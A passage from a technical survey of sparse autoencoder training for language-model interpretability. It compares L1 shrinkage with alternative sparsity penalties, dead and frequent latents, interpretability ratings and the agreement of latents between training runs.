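Researchers also still train new SAEs with L1 penalties, often on something other than language models' residual streams. *SAE-RNA* (2025) trained them on a model of RNA sequences. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) trained one for each attention head it studied, on the query vectors that determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. Its loss also penalizes large encoder biases. This should discourage the lowered biases that make activations too small.

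An L1 penalty in the loss does not by itself mean that the shrinkage is large. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on an image classifier that identifies aircraft. The coefficient of 0.01 looks high compared with those of the first language-model SAEs. But Sharma averaged the penalty over all 8,192 latents and the squared error over only 768 dimensions. If the decoder directions have length one, the one-latent formula then gives a cut of

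$$\frac{0.01 \times 768}{2 \times 8192} \approx 0.0005$$

The latents that Sharma examined had maximum activations of around 0.8, so the cut would be less than 0.1% of that. The SAE explained 99.8% of the variance in the classifier's activations, so the strong latents can't have shrunk much. A penalty this weak also does little to turn latents off.

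## Sparsity penalties that spare strong activations

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by changing the activation function. Researchers have also kept the ReLU and replaced the L1 penalty with one that rises quickly for weak activations and flattens for strong ones, as SCAD and MCP do in regression.

### The slope of the penalty

As in regression, the slope of the penalty determines the shrinkage. For one latent with the loss $(g-a)^2 + \lambda\,p(a)$, where $g$ is the feature's strength, the best nonzero activation is

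$$a = g - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,p'(a)$$

The table gives the slope $p'(a)$ for L1 and several replacements.

| Penalty | Formula | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | $\sqrt{a}$ | Infinite | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| Lp with p = 0.2 | $a^{0.2}$ | Infinite | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Logarithm | $\log(1+a)$ | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Fraction | $a/(a+0.2)$ | 5 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
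| Tanh | $\tanh(a)$ | 1 | 0.99 | Almost 0 |

With λ = 1, an activation near 10 loses 0.5 under L1, about 0.08 under the square root and practically nothing under tanh.

These penalties can also separate active latents from inactive ones more clearly than L1 does. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) compared L1 with a logarithmic penalty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Activation sizes under L1 ranged from tiny to large with no clear gap between active and inactive latents, while the logarithmic penalty produced one.

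### Several minima

The slope of every replacement in the table falls as the activation grows, so these penalties can give the loss several local minima, as SCAD and MCP can.

For a feature of strength 2 with λ = 1, the loss under L1 has a single minimum, at an activation of 1.5. Under the square-root penalty, it has one minimum at 1.81, with a loss of 1.38, and another at 0, with a loss of 4. Gradient descent reaches the minimum at 1.81 only if the activation starts above about 0.016. Below that point, the penalty is so steep that it pushes the activation to zero even though the feature is strong. Every Lp penalty with p below 1 has this problem, because its slope grows without limit near zero.

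The logarithm and tanh penalties in the table are no steeper than L1 at zero, so they don't trap a single latent this way. If its feature is stronger than λ/2, the loss still pushes the latent's activation up from zero. But the loss can have several minima when latents overlap or λ is large.

### p-annealing

On their chess and Othello models, Karvonen and colleagues started with L1 and changed the penalty gradually. Their method, p-annealing, uses the penalty

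$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step. The exponent $p_s$ stays at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, a little over a quarter of training, and then falls in a straight line to 0.2. In early experiments, low values of $p$ had made training more likely to get stuck in local minima. Starting with L1 lets the SAE find a good region first.

Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty. For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8 when $p$ is 1 and 2.23 when $p$ is 0.2. A λ that suits the end of training would therefore be far too weak at the start, and Karvonen and colleagues found that keeping it constant was worse than using a fixed $p$ throughout. They update it at each step:

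$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

Both sums run over the latents' activations in recent batches. The update keeps the total penalty about the same when $p$ changes, but shrinking the activations reduces the penalty less when $p$ is lower. Lowering every activation by 1% reduces an L1 penalty by 1%, but a penalty with $p$ = 0.2 by only about 0.2%.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of the two models. SAEs with p-annealing consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty. They matched Gated SAEs on coverage, which measures how well the best single latent identifies each fact about the board, averaged over all the facts. Gated SAEs sometimes recovered more of the model's loss but needed more computation.

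p-annealing reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. γ was about 0.98 on chess but only about 0.80 on Othello, which Karvonen and colleagues thought might reflect differences in the models or the data. A penalty with $p$ = 0.2 still has some slope at every activation, so p-annealing should reduce shrinkage without removing it entirely.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, combined p-annealing with a constraint on the encoder. They had noticed that, in many SAEs, some latents have encoder weights almost perpendicular to their decoder directions. Such a latent hardly responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Aligned training requires every latent to satisfy

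$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights. To enforce this, they train an unconstrained vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and add just enough of the decoder direction to it:

$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1-\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If the input contains $\mathbf{d}_i$ at strength 3 and nothing else, the encoder computes exactly 3 before adding the bias. The bias can still subtract λ/2, so alignment alone does not remove L1 shrinkage. Brzozowski and Chung treat misalignment and shrinkage as separate problems, so they combined the two methods.

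They tested the combination on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and three random seeds. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of the latents never fired, compared with about 20% in their standard L1 SAEs of this size, so p-annealing may itself kill some latents. The penalty's steep slope near zero is a plausible cause, but these tests did not isolate its effect. With the combination, nearly all latents fired at every level of sparsity. The combination also explained more variance at most levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the language model's loss at the sparsest settings.

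### Square roots and fractions

Riggs and Brinkmann tested a square-root penalty in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* (2024), a forum post. They wanted to remove weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. In an ordinary SAE for Pythia-70M, they could halve L0 by setting every activation below a single cutoff to zero, but this raised the language model's loss by about 0.08. A penalty that is harsher on weak activations might train the SAE not to rely on them.

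Square-root SAEs gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's loss, except when fewer than about 15 latents were active. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. The norm ratio improved most, but the directions of the reconstructions also became more accurate. More accurate directions raise the norm ratio too, so not all of its improvement came from less shrinkage. More latents fired very rarely. Taking the square root twice worked worse than taking it once.

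With the same λ, the square root is steeper than L1 only for activations below 0.25. Riggs and Brinkmann suggested moving a boundary like this by multiplying activations by 0.1 before taking the square root, which is equivalent to multiplying λ by about 0.32, since $\sqrt{0.1a} \approx 0.32\sqrt{a}$. For any power of the activation, rescaling activations has the same effect as changing λ. The other replacements for L1 can include a separate constant that determines where they flatten.

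*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, another forum post, used the fraction $a/(a+\epsilon)$ as the sparsity penalty, with ε = 0.2. The fraction is near 0 for very weak activations and near 1 for strong ones, so its sum over latents approximates L0. The loss also penalised latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. The table compares an existing L1 SAE with three of the resulting SAEs, which were trained on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents each.

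| SAE | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Fraction, weak penalty | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| Fraction, medium penalty | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Fraction, strong penalty | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The SAE with the medium penalty had 6% fewer active latents than the L1 SAE and about 30% less error. Its total activation was also much higher, as expected with less shrinkage.

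Part of the improvement came from the term that kept latents alive. Without it, at least half of the latents often died and the error was several times higher. SAEs trained with that term and an ordinary L1 penalty had similar error to the fraction SAEs, but about twice the L0. The fraction therefore helped, but only alongside something that prevented dead latents.

One of these SAEs had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 SAE had none. Several seemed to track a token's position in the text. A tanh penalty tested in the same study worked less well than the fraction but produced no such high-frequency latents.

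### Why Anthropic set tanh aside

Anthropic had a different experience with tanh. In February 2024, Anthropic reported experiments with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Ba)$$

The penalty's slope near zero is $A$, so it pushes down a barely active latent as strongly as L1 does. $B$ determines how soon the penalty flattens, and a latent can add at most $A/B$ to the loss on one token. The team believed that shrinkage was at least part of the reason its SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than it had hoped.

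The tanh SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to high-frequency latents, which were far more common than under L1. The most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. They tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and several small changes to the autoencoder, but none of this solved the problem.

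Anthropic had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 prevents high-frequency latents because it penalises strong activations. In the simplest version of this idea, only the total downward pressure on a latent matters, so a strong enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the high-frequency latents. It did not. But raising $A$ would add little pressure on a latent that fires strongly on many tokens, because tanh is nearly flat at high activations. With $A$ = 1,000 and $B$ = 1, the slope at an activation of 10 is still less than 0.00001.

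The team set the tanh penalty aside, though it still expected that some modified sparsity penalty might solve shrinkage. It thought Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning without a penalty was more promising. Tanh did well on both reconstruction and L0, so those two measures alone are not enough for choosing a penalty.

### Tanh in Anthropic's 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that uses tanh again, this time with JumpReLU. If $\theta_i$ is the threshold of latent $i$, the loss is

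$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. For an ordinary SAE, the target $\mathbf{y}$ is the input, but the same loss can train an autoencoder to predict a different vector.

The second term is the tanh penalty, with $c$ = 4 and a default $\lambda_S$ of 20. It multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's decoder direction, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions to compensate. $\lambda_S$ rises steadily from zero over the whole of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the full penalty applies.

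With JumpReLU, this penalty nearly counts the active latents, much as an L0 penalty does. Each threshold starts at about 1.1. If the decoder direction has length one, an activation just above that threshold already brings the tanh term to 0.9997. Every active latent therefore adds nearly $\lambda_S$ to the loss, however strong it is. By the one-latent formula, the remaining slope would lower an activation of 1.1 by only about 0.02. An activation of 0.5 would shrink far more, but the latent could output that value only if its threshold fell below 0.5.

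The third term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, penalises latents that don't fire. In the published formula, $f_i$ is the latent's output, which is zero when the latent is off, so the term encourages a lower threshold. Judging by the name, Anthropic may use the value before the threshold in practice. The term would then also push that value up. Either way, an inactive latent becomes slightly more likely to fire. The coefficient is only 0.000003 because the term applies to nearly every latent on every input. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

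The recipe estimates the missing gradient at the threshold much as *Jumping Ahead* does, but uses the estimate to train all the parameters, not just the thresholds. It also uses a much wider window. Anthropic sets the width to 2 for activation vectors whose average length is the square root of their dimension. On that scale, the width of 0.001 in *Jumping Ahead* would be about 0.06 for a vector with 4,096 entries.

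Anthropic also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, to avoid dead latents. The team did not test every choice separately and published no comparison of the tanh penalty with others in this setting.

### Penalties that ignore scale

A normalised SAE keeps the L1 penalty but puts the tanh in the activation function:

$$f_i = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i + \text{noise})\big)$$

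Here $z_i$ is the encoder's value. Activations can't exceed 1, but decoder directions can have any length. A strong contribution can therefore come from a long direction instead of a large activation, so the L1 penalty does not shrink it. Without noise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by scaling activations down and decoder directions up. The noise prevents this by drowning out tiny activations, which encourages latents to be either off or close to 1.

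But a latent that is nearly always 0 or 1 is bad at representing a feature whose strength varies, so the SAE may need several latents that point the same way with different lengths. In small experiments on GPT-2, normalised SAEs learned some nearly parallel directions. Their reconstructions were close to the right length, but training took longer and the reconstruction error was slightly higher.

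*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) instead replaces L1 with Hoyer's density measure, which depends on the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling all the activations doesn't change this ratio, so the penalty doesn't push their overall scale up or down.

Penalizing the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm can still distort individual activations. For two activations of 1 and 3, the ratio is $4/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.26. Lowering the 1 or raising the 3 reduces the ratio. The penalty therefore pushes the smaller activation down and the larger one up, which could make strong activations too high instead of too low.

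### Starved latents

The L1 penalty can also kill latents by pushing their activations to zero before they learn a useful direction. Anthropic described this in 2024 as a constant struggle. A new latent with a bad decoder direction makes the reconstruction worse whenever it fires, so both the error and the penalty push its activation down. Once its encoder value is negative on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient and the latent can't recover.

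Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation and trace it to the geometry of the lasso problem that the encoder has to approximate. When two active latents have similar directions, a small change in the input can require a large change in their best activations. If the directions have cosine ρ and the input moves by a distance δ, the difference between the two activations can change by as much as

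$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

For δ = 0.1, the largest possible change is 0.22 when the cosine is 0.6 and 1.41 when it is 0.99. An encoder with a single linear layer would need very large weights to follow such changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead leaves these latents permanently off.

However, least squares on the same two latents gives the same formula, so this sensitivity exists even without an L1 penalty. The argument explains why similar directions are hard for an encoder, but it doesn't show that L1 is the only cause of starvation.

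Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, changes the penalty in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2\sum_i f_i^2$$

The weights $w_i$ adapt Zou's adaptive lasso to continuous training. For each latent, the method keeps a running average $\bar f_i$ of its activation over all tokens. It then compares this with $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$, the mean of the running averages for the most active 5% of latents:

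$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar f_{\text{ref}}}{\bar f_i}\right)^{q}$$

In the main experiments, $q$ is 0.5, and the weights must stay between 0.01 and 10. They all start at 1 and adapt only after 4,000 steps, because otherwise a latent that happened to start out weak would get a large penalty and die.

The squared penalty is meant to stabilise the best activations when latents have similar directions. Its slope, $2\lambda_2 f_i$, grows with the activation. For the larger model, λ₂ was 0.0001, too small to cause noticeable shrinkage or add much stability. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the activations can't change by more than $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input. With λ₂ = 0.0001, that factor is about 35.

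These weights depend on a latent's average activation, not its activation on a particular token, so the method spares latents that are active on average and can shrink rare ones heavily. Suppose two latents always have an activation of 2 when they fire, but one fires on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%. Their running averages are 0.2 and 0.002. If the reference value is 0.2, the weights are 1 and 10, so the rare latent shrinks ten times as much as the common one.

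Chaudhry and colleagues explain this mechanism in two conflicting ways. They first say that consistently active latents get small penalty weights, as the formula implies. Later they attribute the better use of the dictionary to heavier penalties on the most active latents. The formula penalizes those latents less, so the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

They compared their SAEs with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, using 131,072.

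| Model | Design | L0 | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 16.0 | 2.3% | 68.0% |
| Pythia-70M | Adaptive | 18.2 | 6.6% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 128.0 | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| Pythia-70M | Adaptive | 127.5 | 3.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 32.0 | 88.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 34.5 | 55.4% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 127.8 | 80.3% | 65.6% |
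| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 125.8 | 39.3% | 46.9% |

The adaptive SAEs had fewer dead latents than the TopK SAEs in most settings but always reconstructed less accurately. The loss of accuracy was severe on Llama. The TopK SAEs lacked the auxiliary loss that OpenAI uses to revive dead latents, so these results are weak evidence on whether the adaptive penalty is better than TopK as researchers normally train it.

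Some shrinkage also seems to have remained in the adaptive SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues divided the sum of the absolute values of the reconstruction's entries by the same sum for the input. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, this ratio was 0.954 for TopK and 0.876 for the adaptive SAE. Like the norm ratio, it falls when a reconstruction misses part of the input, even without shrinkage. The TopK SAE explained 90.4% of the variance and the adaptive SAE explained 85.4%. Unbiased reconstructions that explained as much would have norm ratios of roughly 0.95 and 0.92. By this rough estimate, the TopK SAE had almost no shrinkage, and the adaptive SAE's reconstructions were still about 5% too small.

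## What is lost when large activations are no longer penalised

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and SAEs whose penalties level off as activations grow, let a latent activate strongly with little or no penalty. This reduces or removes shrinkage, but penalising large activations may also have had benefits. Anthropic's tanh penalty was an early sign of this, since it improved reconstruction but produced many latents that fired often and were hard to interpret.

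### What a charge on size discourages

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with an average activation of $\bar a$ when it does. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda p \bar a$ to the average loss, and an L0 penalty adds $\lambda p$. For a latent that fires on 40% of tokens with an average activation of 10, L1 adds 4λ, while L0 adds 0.4λ regardless of how strong the activations are. TopK has no sparsity penalty, so it adds nothing to the loss for this latent's activations.

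The L1 penalty rarely outweighs the benefit of a strongly activating latent, because firing more often increases the latent's total penalty and its contribution to reconstruction in the same proportion. The penalty matters more when an SAE could reconstruct the same inputs in several ways.

Suppose eight features have evenly spaced directions in a plane, and each input contains one of them at strength 10. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, and rebuilds each diagonal feature from the two nearest latents, each with an activation of 7.07.

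| Dictionary | Active latents per input | Firing frequency of each latent | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight aligned latents | 1 | 12.5% | 10 |
| Four perpendicular latents | 1.5 | 37.5% | 12.1 |

A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can reconstruct every input perfectly with either dictionary, so its loss does not favour the latents that match the features. Four perpendicular latents at any other angle would reconstruct the inputs equally well, and two training runs could easily learn different sets. An L1 penalty is 21% higher for the four frequent latents than for the eight aligned ones.

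Delisle and Tan prove the general result that if decoder directions have length one and the activations reconstruct a vector exactly, the activations must add up to at least the vector's length. The sum equals that length only if every active latent points along the vector.

An L0 penalty is also higher for the four latents, because they need 1.5 active latents per input instead of 1. But in a JumpReLU SAE, that penalty trains only the thresholds, so it cannot rotate the decoder directions. Under L1, each small rotation toward a feature lowers the penalty. Two latents at an angle θ on either side of a feature of strength 10 need a total activation of $10/\cos\theta$, which falls from 14.1 at 45 degrees to 11.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at zero.

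The same pull can do harm when two separate features often occur together, because it tilts their latents' directions towards each other, as discussed earlier for the decoder.

### How often latents fire

Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic counted frequent latents when they compared the three designs in June 2024.

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
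|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The TopK SAE with $k = 20$ had four times as many latents with an activation frequency above 1% as the L1 SAE, although its L0 was about half as high. Cunningham and Conerly concluded that Gated and TopK SAEs both have a larger number of frequent latents than L1 SAEs. The Gated SAE did have more at the 0.1% cutoff, but not at 1%.

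L0 equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so the table implies that the L1 SAE's 360 most frequent latents can supply at most 16.5 of its 38 active latents per token. More than half of the 38 must come from latents that each fire on no more than one token in a thousand.

*Jumping Ahead* made similar counts on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B but did not include L1 SAEs. Latents firing on over 10% of tokens were more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones, but even at the highest L0 they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of about 131,000 latents.

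The two studies differ on how many Gated SAE latents fire on more than 1% of tokens. In Anthropic's table, the Gated SAE has the fewest such latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. With L0 near 70, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small, separate group of latents that fired very frequently. Gated SAEs lacked that group but had more latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

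Anthropic's figure comes from one Gated SAE with an L0 of 37, trained on a different model and with a modified loss, so the studies may not conflict. In both, Gated SAEs have fewer of the most frequently active latents than TopK SAEs, probably because the gate still has an L1 penalty, which grows with the gate value.

### Human ratings of interpretability

Three blinded studies asked people to judge latents without knowing which design they came from.

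| Study | Designs | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | L1, Gated | 342 | Gated slightly higher, p = .060 |
| *Jumping Ahead* | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | 405 | Similar ratings |
| Anthropic | L1, Gated, TopK | 100 | No discernible difference |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rate 192 latents from Gemma-7B. Raters judged whether each latent was interpretable, answering "Yes" (2 points), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0). The analysis compared 171 pairs, each with one L1 latent and one Gated latent from the same place in the same model, rated by the same person. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If the designs were equally interpretable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = .060). The result was not clear for either model alone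 (p = .15 and p = .13).

Judging by the width of that interval, the true difference would have had to be about 0.2 points for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. One latent in ten going from "No" to "Yes" would make a difference of that size. The study makes a large loss of interpretability from gating unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small change in either direction.

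The 405 ratings in *Jumping Ahead* cover 135 latents per design. If about half of the latents are interpretable, the interpretable share would have to differ by about 17 percentage points between two designs for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Anthropic's raters scored each latent from 1 to 5 on consistency and complexity. Consistency measured how well the examples fitted one pattern. Complexity ranged from a single token, such as an opening bracket, to an abstract theme, such as "feelings of togetherness". With 100 latents across three designs, the test could detect only large differences. Cunningham and Conerly also warned that a couple of unintelligible latents could noticeably change the consistency results.

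The raters were not shown the weakest activations, because Gated and TopK SAEs have recognisably different patterns there. This kept the test blind, but it excluded the range where a change of penalty might matter most.

These studies provide little evidence about very frequent latents because they sampled latents at random. If 0.06% of latents fire on over 10% of tokens, a random sample of 135 has about an 8% chance of including any.

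### Automated ratings and the weight of frequent latents

Automated ratings cover more latents. Anthropic had a language model explain 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs and predict their activations from the explanations. A Gated SAE and the TopK SAE with $k = 20$ scored as well as an L1 SAE that had a lower L0 and much worse reconstruction. The comparison may favour the Gated and TopK SAEs, because activations may be easier to predict when fewer of them are weak.

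A similar test in *Jumping Ahead* covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and slightly favoured JumpReLU over Gated SAEs. Latents from an SAE with random weights scored much worse but still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that a latent is interpretable.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in averaging such scores over latents. An SAE for vectors with $N$ entries could have $N$ latents that reconstruct everything and many more that each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens. Its average score would be excellent, even though the $N$ latents responsible for the reconstruction would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each latent's score by how often it fires, which better reflects what a researcher would see on a typical token.

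The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. With weighting, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, and Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. Latents that activated more often also scored lower at every level of sparsity. This is stronger evidence than the human ratings gave that frequent latents reduce interpretability, but it doesn't show that an L1 SAE would have scored higher, because the comparison didn't include one.

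### Frequent latents that reflect the model

A latent may fire often because the language model uses that direction on most tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained an SAE and found the latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.
2. They removed the subspace that those latents span from the model's activations.
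3. They trained a new SAE on what remained.

A new SAE trained on activations with the subspace of the frequent latents removed learned almost no frequent latents. When the subspace of an equal number of infrequent latents was removed instead, the new SAE did learn frequent latents. Frequent latents therefore depend on something in the activations and are not just a product of the training method.

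Sun and colleagues also found roles for some of these latents. Several track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, and others affect how uncertain the model's predictions are. In layer 25, 21 latents that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter make up 20% of all frequent latents. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent latents they studied, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

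Most of the high-frequency latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because activations cannot be negative. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that different training runs find the same subspace but divide it into different latents. The four perpendicular latents in the earlier example have the same ambiguity, because they span the same plane however they are rotated within it. A real subspace can therefore produce latents that have no individual meaning, and an L1 penalty might help choose among the possible sets of latents.

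### Agreement between training runs

Delisle and Tan tested this in November 2026, starting from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values can put most of the variance in a middle layer's activations along a single direction. In seven of their ten models, that direction held at least 93% of the variance.

TopK SAEs rebuild this direction from many partly aligned latents. Each SAE had 38 to 106 of these latents, about 1% of those in use. At most 2.6% of them matched a latent in another training run, meaning the two decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On GPT-2's massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction.

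These latents are among the most important, as measured by how much removing one harms the model's predictions. Their parts that point away from the dominant direction cancel out, and removing one latent leaves some of those parts uncancelled. Among other latents, by contrast, the more important ones matched slightly more often. This fits with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that latents that fail to recur usually have little effect individually but lie in subspaces that do recur.

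In a comparison across eight models, with five training runs per design and an L0 of about 58 to 65, L1 SAEs agreed much better between runs:

| Design | Top 50 latents with a match | All latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 95–99% | 71–84% |
| TopK | 6–84% | 47–67% |
| BatchTopK | 15–84% | 43–70% |

To test whether the penalty on activation size was responsible, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty with coefficient β to the TopK loss. The error in the table is the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction. The GPT-2 results are averages over five runs, and the Pythia-1.4B results compare two runs.

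| Model | β | Top 50 with a match | All latents with a match | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.94% |
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.89% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.87% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64.0 | 22.77% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.000001 to 0.003 | 8–12% | 62–64% | 64.0 | 22.75–22.76% |
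| Pythia-1.4B | 0.01 | 16% | 63.5% | 64.0 | 22.72% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.03 | 46% | 63.8% | 63.7 | 22.70% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 94% | 67.5% | 62.9 | 22.66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.3 | 94% | 71.8% | 62.6 | 22.76% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62.3 | 23.38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 49.7 | 27.29% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8.4 | 53.50% |

A moderate penalty made the most important latents reproducible without increasing reconstruction error. On Pythia-1.4B, raising the agreement of the whole dictionary to 88% increased the error by a fifth, and some of that agreement may have come from the lower L0.

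A moderate penalty should bring back little shrinkage. If the loss sums the squared error over coordinates, β = 0.3 lowers an isolated latent's activation by 0.15. The errors reported for GPT-2 suggest that a typical activation is around 7, so it would be about 2% lower.

However, β = 0.3 left an average of only 0.05 latents active in a separate series of GPT-2 runs. This may be because those runs averaged the error over GPT-2's 768 coordinates, which would make the cut about 115. Anyone adding such a penalty would need to tune it for their own loss.

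An experiment with Gated SAEs points more directly to the penalty on activation size. These SAEs already have an L1 penalty on the gate, but only 11% of the top 50 latents on GPT-2 had a match. Adding a penalty on the activations, with β = 0.3, raised this to 98% and lowered the error from 15.7% to 14.6%. In a further test with β = 0.1, Delisle and Tan found matches for 89% of the latents when the added penalty could train only the biases and scale factors that set a latent's strength, and for 10% when it could train only the shared encoder weights.

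On GPT-2, β = 0.3 increased the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to 1,307, although the two-dimensional example suggests that the penalty would replace many such latents with one aligned latent. Of the 1,307, 72% now had a match. The matched latents also agreed in the parts that point away from the dominant direction, so the shared direction alone doesn't explain the matches. Many latents may have tilted towards the dominant direction because this lowers the total activation, in which case some of the agreement is a shared distortion. Two runs with the same bias can make the same mistakes, so matches between them don't show that the directions are correct.

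Delisle and Tan also found a remedy that does not penalise large activations, which is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than average, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that had a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside that direction in every model they tested, but it did not consistently improve agreement across the whole dictionary. On GPT-2, adding the penalty (β = 0.3) after removing the direction still raised overall agreement from 44% to 58%, so the penalty does more than deal with massive activations.

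### Whether a low L0 is enough

Cunningham and Conerly argued that frequent latents are a serious problem only when L0 is high. In a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on over 10% of tokens, and most of these appeared uninterpretable. They did not find the most frequent latents pathological in an SAE with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents. They recommended aiming for a lower L0, since the newer designs reconstruct well with few active latents. They also suggested that Anthropic's tanh penalty may have been less harmful than it had seemed.

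Other results support the link with L0. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small started learning many frequently active latents at around $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$. As $k$ approaches 768, the number of entries in GPT-2 small's activation vectors, an SAE can do well by learning the directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents recurred across training runs at $k = 64$, about 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$.

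Lowering L0 reduces the number of partly aligned latents but does not eliminate them. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, the typical number was about 70 at $k = 128$, 65 at $k = 64$ and 35 at $k = 32$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that lowering L0 too far also makes latents mix features.

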